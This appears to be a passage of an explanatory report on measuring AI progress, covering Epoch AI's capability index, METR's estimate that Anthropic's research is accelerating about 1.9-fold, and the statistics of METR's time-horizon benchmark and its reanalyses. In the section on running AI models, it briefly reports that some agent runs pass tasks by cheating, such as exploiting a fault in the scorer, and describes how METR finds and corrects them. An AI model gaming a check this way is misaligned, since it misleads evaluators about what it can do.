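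With moderate noise in the scores, detection took 2 to 3 months. An eightfold increase in noise made it take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection came 27% sooner when every AI model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If one period in five really contained an acceleration and the method caught every one, only 40% of the accelerations it reported would be real. The paper therefore recommends treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

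The same procedure, applied to real AI models, put a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the researchers' threshold of 2. Other data support some acceleration that year. Epoch AI reports a 90% acceleration in the index and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dates to October 2024.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

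Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a value on AECI can't be compared directly with the same value on Epoch AI's index. The kinds of tests probably differ too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives scores at the top of Epoch AI's.

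METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most consequential use of such an index so far. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI.

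METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a danger threshold was 24 months away at the old pace, it would be about 13 months away at the new one, or between 9 and 16 months across the interval. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Those would put the threshold anywhere from 8 to 22 months away, so the choice of method adds uncertainty beyond the 95% interval.

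METR based its wider judgment on more than the index. Most of the staff involved thought that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The ratio of 1.9 depends on the estimate of Anthropic's earlier rate of progress, which may have been unusually low. If the true earlier rate was a quarter higher than the estimate, the ratio falls to 1.5. Including AI models from every developer lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its AI models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and averages over saturated benchmarks can make steady progress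 look faster.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased AI models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training finished between July and October.

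### A jump, a steeper line or a late arrival

Patterns other than two straight lines also fit the data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment page, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a sudden jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the data well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of slope. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump happens once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the gains. After the jump, a threshold 24 months away at the old pace would be about 15 months away at 1.63 times that pace.

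METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal AI model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

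The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a rival explanation. The 2024 break in Epoch AI's index was mostly a speedup at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Anthropic's break may therefore reflect the same change in training methods, made a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier speedup to help from AI agents, which were too weak at the time.

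This is a serious objection to treating the whole factor of 1.9 as AI speeding up its own development. METR thought that other causes played a large part in late 2025. For AI to account for most of the acceleration a year later, its contribution must have grown quickly while those causes faded or were overtaken. dprkay suggests that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently, which would fit. The pace may level off if the cause was a single improvement in training, or keep rising if AI is doing more of the research with each generation.

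Readers can't settle this from the published evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment about the causes and on a single graph for the claim about speed.

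### A threshold set as a ratio of speeds

Most danger thresholds are defined by something an AI model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable AI models, also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup below a factor of 2.

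A confidential version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the confidential version. An Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

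METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July AI models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and thought from reading its report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood.

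Part of the difficulty is deciding whether to count the total speedup or only the part due to AI. If progress runs at twice the old pace and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, so the total speedup reaches a factor of 2 but AI's contribution does not. Over METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation puts AI's contribution between 1.24 and 2.6. Benchmark scores alone cannot show whether Anthropic has reached a factor of 2 by either measure.

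### Why "twice as fast" needs an interval scale

Comparing speeds also requires the index to do more than rank models correctly. Suppose an AI developer's best score rises from 120 to 130 in one year and to 150 in the next. The table shows these three scores on four scales.

| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | Second year's gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index score x | 120 | 130 | 150 | 2 |
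| New origin and unit, 2(x − 120) | 0 | 20 | 60 | 2 |
| Logarithm to base 2 of (x − 110) | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 1 |
| Time horizon in hours, doubling every 5 points | 1 | 4 | 64 | 20 |

Progress is still twice as fast in the second year if the scale's origin is moved or its unit is changed, but on the logarithmic scale it does not speed up. The last row converts points to hours, assuming a starting time horizon of one hour that doubles every 5 points, a rough equivalence Epoch AI observed when it launched the index. In hours, the second year's progress was 20 times the first's. All four scales rank the AI models in the same order.

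Epoch AI says that its scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change of slope means faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. The claim of linearity rests on the assumed S-shaped curve. Stretching the scale above 140 to twice its length would make steady progress appear to double in speed there. Benchmarks whose useful range lay wholly above 140 would fit equally well, with their discrimination parameters halved. Only benchmarks with informative scores on both sides of 140 would fit worse, because their curves would become lopsided. The data therefore give some evidence about whether equal steps on the index represent equal progress, but much less than the neatness of the index suggests.

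Lewis says there is no good scale for general capability. He compares the index to IQ, where the statistical method determines the size of the steps. Nobody has shown that the step from 115 to 130 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Similarly, if someone's chance of outscoring you on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% to 88%, they have moved up two equal steps in logits, but their mathematical ability has not necessarily increased by two equal amounts.

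Lewis argues that the close match between the index and the time horizon may not confirm the 2024 acceleration, because benchmarks are partly products of the AI models they test. Designers write new benchmarks to challenge current models, so a distortion in that process could produce the acceleration in both measures. dprkay raises the related possibility that this back-and-forth between designers and developers makes the index tend toward straight lines.

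A better defense of the acceleration claim doesn't require equal steps over the whole scale. A smooth rescaling stretches the scale by the same factor just before and just after a sudden change in speed, so the ratio of the two speeds stays the same. If the developer in the table changed speed abruptly at 130, the logarithmic scale would show its speed halving during the first year, doubling at the break and then halving again. The average gains would be equal, but the break would still be there, and anyone who preferred that scale would have to explain the odd pattern.

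This defense requires precise measurements close to the break. One version of the index gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which is nearly 7 points wide, or about half a year of progress at 14 points a year. METR had to compare slopes over many months on each side of the break, and the choice of scale matters again over periods that long.

Comparing two developers over the same range of scores also avoids the problem. If one takes 12 months to go from 140 to 150 and the other takes 6, the second was twice as fast over that range on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. This method doesn't work for the Anthropic estimate, because that estimate compares the company's recent AI models with its earlier, weaker ones.

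### Several kinds of progress in one number

An index can also show acceleration when no skill is improving faster than before. Suppose AI models gain a steady 10 points a year in mathematics and 20 in coding. If mathematics makes up 80% of the informative benchmarks at first and 20% later, with coding making up the rest, an average weighted by those shares rises by 12 points a year at first and 18 later. This 1.5-fold acceleration comes only from the change in the mix of benchmarks.

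There is good evidence that benchmark scores have more than one dimension. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems, than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires a model to interpret images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The paper also cites Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first resembled general capability, and the second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

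According to the paper, one number still predicts most scores well. The average R² between predicted and actual results was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. This is enough to justify the index as a summary, but it gives less support for relying on a ratio of slopes, because a second component that grows in importance over time could change the slope while hardly affecting the fit.

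The tasks that benchmarks leave out may matter more than how the included ones are weighted. Benchmarks favor work that a program can check, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that extrapolations from ECI scores greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. METR likewise limited its judgment to well-specified tasks. The saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks is also part of a wider problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's separate update of 20 November, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

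A narrower index may be a better guide to a particular danger. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, and the hacking index includes many benchmarks that the general one leaves out. Epoch AI scales these indexes to the same level as the general one, so an AI model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The narrower indexes can show which models are unusually good at hacking for their general capability, but the scaling could hide it if hacking skill as a whole were advancing faster than other skills.

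## METR's fifty-percent time horizon, 2025 to 2026

An ECI score of 150 has meaning only relative to the other AI models and benchmarks in the index. METR's time horizon instead uses the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, a unit from outside AI testing. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

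Timing people on a task also gives it a place on the scale, even if no AI model has passed it. Item response theory can't give such a task a finite difficulty from the AI results alone. A danger threshold of 50% success on tasks of a certain length therefore has a fixed position on the scale long before any AI model gets close to it. But the method has to assume that tasks become harder for AI at a steady rate as they take people longer.

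### Timing people and running AI models

METR combined three sets of tasks to cover AI models from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to those of 2025. One set has 66 single-step tasks that take software developers between 1 and 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Another, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, has software, machine learning and security tasks that fill much of the range between the other two.

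To find the human times, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. They don't know the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already worked on the project might need much less time.

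When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the ordinary average on a logarithmic scale. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the arithmetic mean is two and a half. A lead author on the 2025 paper, writing for METR, estimates that arithmetic means would make human times about 25% longer across the data. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), including them would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. For tasks without a reliable measured time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

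Each AI model runs inside agent software, which METR chooses and adjusts using a small separate set of tasks. The agent then attempts every task in the main set six times, for a total of over 1,000 runs. Some runs pass by cheating, for example by exploiting a fault in the scorer. METR searches for these runs with language models, keywords and human readers, and several reviewers decide which results to change. METR also checks whether the model had a large enough token budget to finish the work. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

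Many tasks belong to families, such as variants of one programming exercise, and an AI model that passes one variant will probably pass the others. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, which keeps large families from dominating the result. Nine variants of an exercise then count as much as three unrelated tasks.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

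METR fits a separate logistic curve to each AI model's results:

logit of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the AI model's 50% time horizon, and β is how far the logit of the model's predicted chance of success falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the logit is 0 and the predicted chance of success is 50%. This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty, except that each AI model, rather than each task, has its own slope.

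In the four-task example, each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by 3, so β is ln 3, or 1.1. A's odds are 1 to 1 on the 16-minute task and would be 1 to 3 on a 32-minute task. The 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is 1.26 doublings below the 50% horizon, because 3 to the power 1.26 is 4. The 80% horizon is therefore the 50% horizon divided by 2.4.

| Horizon | AI model A | AI model B |
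|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 80% | 6.7 minutes | 26.7 minutes |
| 99% | 0.9 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

Every horizon doubles twice in the eight months from A to B, so the doubling time is four months. The danger threshold, 50% success on the 256-minute task, is two doublings above B, so it is eight months away. The logit scale gave the same forecast because, in this example, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same 1.1 logits.

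Real curves are flatter than the one in the four-task example. In METR's paper of March 2025, 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. That is 2.3 doublings for a difference of 1.4 logits, so each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.6, dividing the odds by 1.8. On such a curve, an AI model doubles its horizon if its success rate on tasks at the old horizon rises from 50% to 65%. In the four-task example, it would have to rise to 75%.

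The curve has only two numbers per AI model, so it can't measure different levels of reliability independently. If an AI model improves only on the hardest tasks, its fitted curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks. A METR author would prefer a more flexible curve if there were enough tasks to fit one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted one and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

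METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. The same author estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human completion time, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect AI model would pass only 98%, so its 99% horizon would be zero. The scale is therefore of little use for assessing attacks that need very high reliability.

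### What a two-hour horizon means

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the length of time an AI model can work on its own. Running for ten hours therefore does not show that an agent has a ten-hour horizon. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up.

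METR says that an AI model with a two-hour horizon falls somewhere between having a 50% chance of passing each two-hour task and reliably passing half of them while always failing the rest. It gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the others. If it had had a 50% chance of passing each task, six attempts per task would have produced mixed results on 97% of them.

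An AI model with a 50% chance of success on every task would solve 98% of tasks within six attempts, according to the pass@k formula. GPT-5's results in METR's data imply that the figure is about two-thirds, so retries help much less than one would expect from the horizon alone. The horizon can also understate the danger from a particular task, because the task an attacker needs may be one that the model always passes.

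METR treats solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because separate pieces of work do not add up to a longer task. By the same logic, an AI needs only a short time horizon to carry out an attack that tries one short method on thousands of computers, however much human work the attack would replace.

The horizon also describes success on METR's own tasks, which mostly come from software, machine learning and security. It can differ by orders of magnitude in other kinds of work. Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the 2025 paper's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake, such as setting off an alarm.

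Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. That is a reasonable warning about the level of the horizon, and Second Thoughts describes how widely people misread the study as confirming that such AI would arrive within five years. Witkin's argument is a weaker objection to the trend. If real conditions made every task as hard as a METR task four times as long, real horizons would be a quarter of the published ones but would double just as often. The trend would be misleading only if this added difficulty changed over time or with task length.

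### The trend reported in March 2025

METR measures the speed of progress by plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and fitting a straight line to the AI models that had the longest horizon when they came out. In March 2025, using 170 tasks, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Comparing only the first and last models gives nearly the same rate. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, had one of 56 minutes, which is 10.7 doublings, or one every 6.7 months.

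The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would stay the same. Individual estimates are rough. In late 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It calculates these intervals by repeating the fit on random samples of the task families, tasks and runs. One author writing for METR had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between AI models are somewhat more precise because they all face the same tasks, but the author still saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

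A straight line on this plot means exponential growth. METR reports that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear trend in hours or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The doublings may still have to speed up at some point, because an AI system that could do any task a person can would have no finite horizon. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If each takes 5% less time, they fit into 80 months.

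It is hard to tell these cases apart from a few years of noisy data, and forecasts depend heavily on which one is right. In a statistical model of AI timelines by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one parameter controls how quickly the doublings speed up. Changing it can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050, according to the author writing for METR.

### Time Horizon 1.1

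In January 2026 METR replaced its original estimates with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 AI models it had measured.

| AI model | Original horizon (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
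|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's new estimates were lower for older AI models and higher for newer ones, so progress looked faster. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times in the original estimates and 6.5 times in the new ones, although neither model had changed. METR attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it has no strict rule for selecting them.

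The choice of software made less difference overall, though it could matter for an individual AI model. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with METR's old software and 164 minutes with Inspect, while o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78. These differences were well within the intervals. METR ran three AI models on the new tasks with both sets of software, and the two estimates for each model were nearly the same.

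The doubling time now depends on the starting date as well as on the tasks.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (original estimates for the oldest AI models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid with the new tasks. The estimated doubling time did fall by about 20%, from 165 days to 131, but that means 26% more doublings per year. AI would reach a danger threshold five doublings away in 32 months at the pace since 2019, 21 months at the new pace since 2023, and 15 months at the new pace since 2024. The longer periods average over more AI models but would hide a recent change in speed.

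The recent speedup is less certain because METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Between February and November of that year, the longest horizon grew from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.7 months. If overestimated task times had made the later horizon twice its true value, the doubling time would be 6.4 months, close to the original trend.

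### When the suite has too few failures

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less. AI models were about to outgrow them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month. METR first estimated the model's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, then on 3 March corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. In April Lee reported an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

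That was twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. Many people saw the jump as a sign of acceleration, but the estimate's confidence interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the pace since 2023. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the jump was real or a measurement artifact, and David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

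The interval extends so far upward because the curve crosses 50% at a task length longer than nearly all the tasks in the test. In the invented example, AI model D, three generations after A, has a horizon of about 17 hours, and its successor E has one of about 68 hours. The longest task in the test takes people a little over 4 hours. D passes it 90% of the time and E passes it 98.8% of the time, so the fourfold gap in horizon has to be estimated entirely from how rarely they fail. In six attempts at that task, D has a 53% chance of never failing and E has a 93% chance.

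If an AI model passes all six attempts and its curve has the same slope as in the example, the tester can be 95% confident that the model's horizon is at least 5 hours 37 minutes. The passes set no upper limit. With real data the slope is also unknown, so a few chance failures on short tasks can flatten the curve and greatly raise the estimated horizon.

Claude Opus 4.6's curve seems to have been very flat. METR's first estimate of its 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes, about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon at the time. For AI models in the 2025 paper, the ratio was about a fifth. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, raising the success rate on tasks at the horizon from 50% to 59% doubles the horizon. Part of the flatness may have come from the regularization mistake that METR corrected in March. Regularization is a penalty that keeps fitted numbers from becoming extreme, and it can make a curve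 flatter than the data.

On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The lower end of the interval remains informative in such cases, so a tester can still use it to show that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold. But showing that a model is still below the threshold requires the upper end, which becomes unreliable when the tasks are too easy. Claude Opus 4.6's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its time horizon could have been well below a 16-hour threshold or two doublings above it.

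### The update of November 2026

METR needed longer tasks, and it presented results from them on 20 November 2026 in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. The new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

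*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original estimate of the doubling time was seven months, although both Faisal and Newsroom America say that the original chart showed about four. Four months is closer to the Time Horizon 1.1 estimate for the period since 2023.

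A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by 10 each year, compared with 3.3 at the original pace. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* had already described growth as tenfold a year when Time Horizon 1.1 came out. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains AI models by rewarding success, took up a sizable share of computing spending. The November figure shows no such slowdown yet.

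The 2025 paper extrapolated its trend and forecast that AI would reach a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030. The November 2026 horizon of 40 hours is 2.1 doublings short of that. At the faster pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would get there in early 2028.

It is less clear what a one-month horizon would mean. An author writing for METR points out that most month-long work involves other people, while METR's earlier tasks were all self-contained. None included an exchange with a manager, so the results can't show whether an AI model with a very long horizon would need as much feedback as an employee or none. A threshold defined as "a month of human work" would have to specify how much feedback the model gets before anyone could test it.

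AI models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI would need this kind of judgment to take over more of AI research. The models probably did worse on these tasks because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kinds of task and was not surprised by the results.

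OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar gap between test tasks and daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula gives a rough horizon from these figures if each range is represented by its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes for the March results and about 2 hours 10 minutes for the October results, or one doubling every five months. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only two ranges and estimated times. Still, the October horizon is far shorter than a work week, and the pace of growth is not much slower than METR's.

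METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times have no more background than the AI model, whereas OpenAI's tasks come from work in progress, where its researchers know the code and the history of the project. Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished AI models for users. A horizon calculated for all of OpenAI's research would therefore change whenever the company's mix of work did, even if its agents stayed the same.

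## Reanalyses of METR's time-horizon data

METR publishes its task results, so other researchers can fit different curves to the same passes and failures. Some of their corrections change how long the horizons are, and others change how fast they grow. In the invented example, B's 64-minute horizon is two doublings, or eight months, short of the 256-minute danger threshold. If A's and B's horizons should both be half as long, the threshold is three doublings away, which takes 12 months at the same pace. If only B's should be halved, the horizon has doubled once in eight months instead of twice, and the threshold is 24 months away.

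### One slope or many

METR fits a separate slope and horizon to each AI model. Alexander Barry tested this choice and others for METR in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

The note followed the regularization mistake that METR corrected in March. METR's program had subtracted a penalty equal to the square of the slope from each curve's fit score, which made the fitted curves too flat. A flatter curve lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong AI model, whose curve crosses 50% among the longest tasks in the suite, and shortens that of a weak one. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by about a quarter of a doubling, to 11 hours 59 minutes. Older AI models' 50% horizons changed less, so the mistake had slightly exaggerated the speed of progress.

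Even without the penalty, a few careless failures on very short tasks can flatten the curve, because a steep curve predicts near-certain success on those tasks. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this only added successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon, and the estimates for most other AI models varied less. Nearly all the results stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals. To choose between the methods, Barry left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted each AI model's results on it. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for all AI models, which puts Opus 4.6's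 horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

If all AI models share the same slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so both horizons double at the same rate. When slopes vary between models, the two horizons can grow at different rates, and a handful of failures on easy tasks may cause some of the difference.

### From human time to difficulty

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, took the shared-slope curve as their baseline in October 2026. They had results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, and they questioned the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Their first alternative is

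logit of success = α − β f(log₂ t),

where α is the AI model's ability, t is the task's human time and f is a smooth curve that never falls. The baseline is the special case in which f is a straight line. Barry had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one to each AI model, which may be why they predicted no better. Here all 26 share one.

The second alternative is a version of item response theory. Each task has its own difficulty, which can differ from the value f gives for its length, and tasks in the same family share part of that deviation. The statistical model also allows an AI model's repeated attempts at one task to have the same outcome more often than the task's difficulty would imply. The researchers find a horizon by averaging predicted success over the whole spread of difficulties at each task length.

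Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. One score tests the 50% horizon directly, with a half-point penalty for every failure on a task shorter than the horizon and every pass on a longer one. Both alternatives beat the baseline on all 12 scores. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so this correction changes current horizons little.

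The reason is that f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in the flat stretch are, on average, about equally hard for AI, whether they take people 3 minutes or 20.

In a hypothetical example, task difficulty rises by 0.5 logits between 3 and 30 minutes and by 2 logits between 30 minutes and 5 hours. An AI model with a 3-minute horizon already passes 38% of 30-minute tasks, and a gain of 0.5 logits in ability multiplies its horizon by ten. After that gain, it passes only 12% of 5-hour tasks and needs a further 2 logits to multiply its horizon by ten again. An error of 0.25 logits in measured ability changes the horizon by a factor of 3.2 in the first range, where difficulty rises slowly, and by a factor of 1.3 in the second.

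Equal steps in human time on METR's chart therefore need not be equal steps in difficulty for AI, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. But this affects the published trend less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted their ability estimates to match the logarithm of METR's horizons, the two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons matched these abilities more closely than they matched the horizons from the same fit.

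This happens because a logistic fit uses an AI model's results on the whole suite, not just those near the 50% point. With one shared slope, the horizon depends only on the weighted number of tasks passed, whichever tasks those are. Ability in the Rasch model works the same way, so the two measures should rank AI models in nearly the same order. Plotted against each other, they also lie close to a straight line, because f bends only over one short stretch. METR's chart is therefore close to a chart of ability on the logit scale with its axis labeled in hours. Those labels are least reliable between 2 and 30 minutes.

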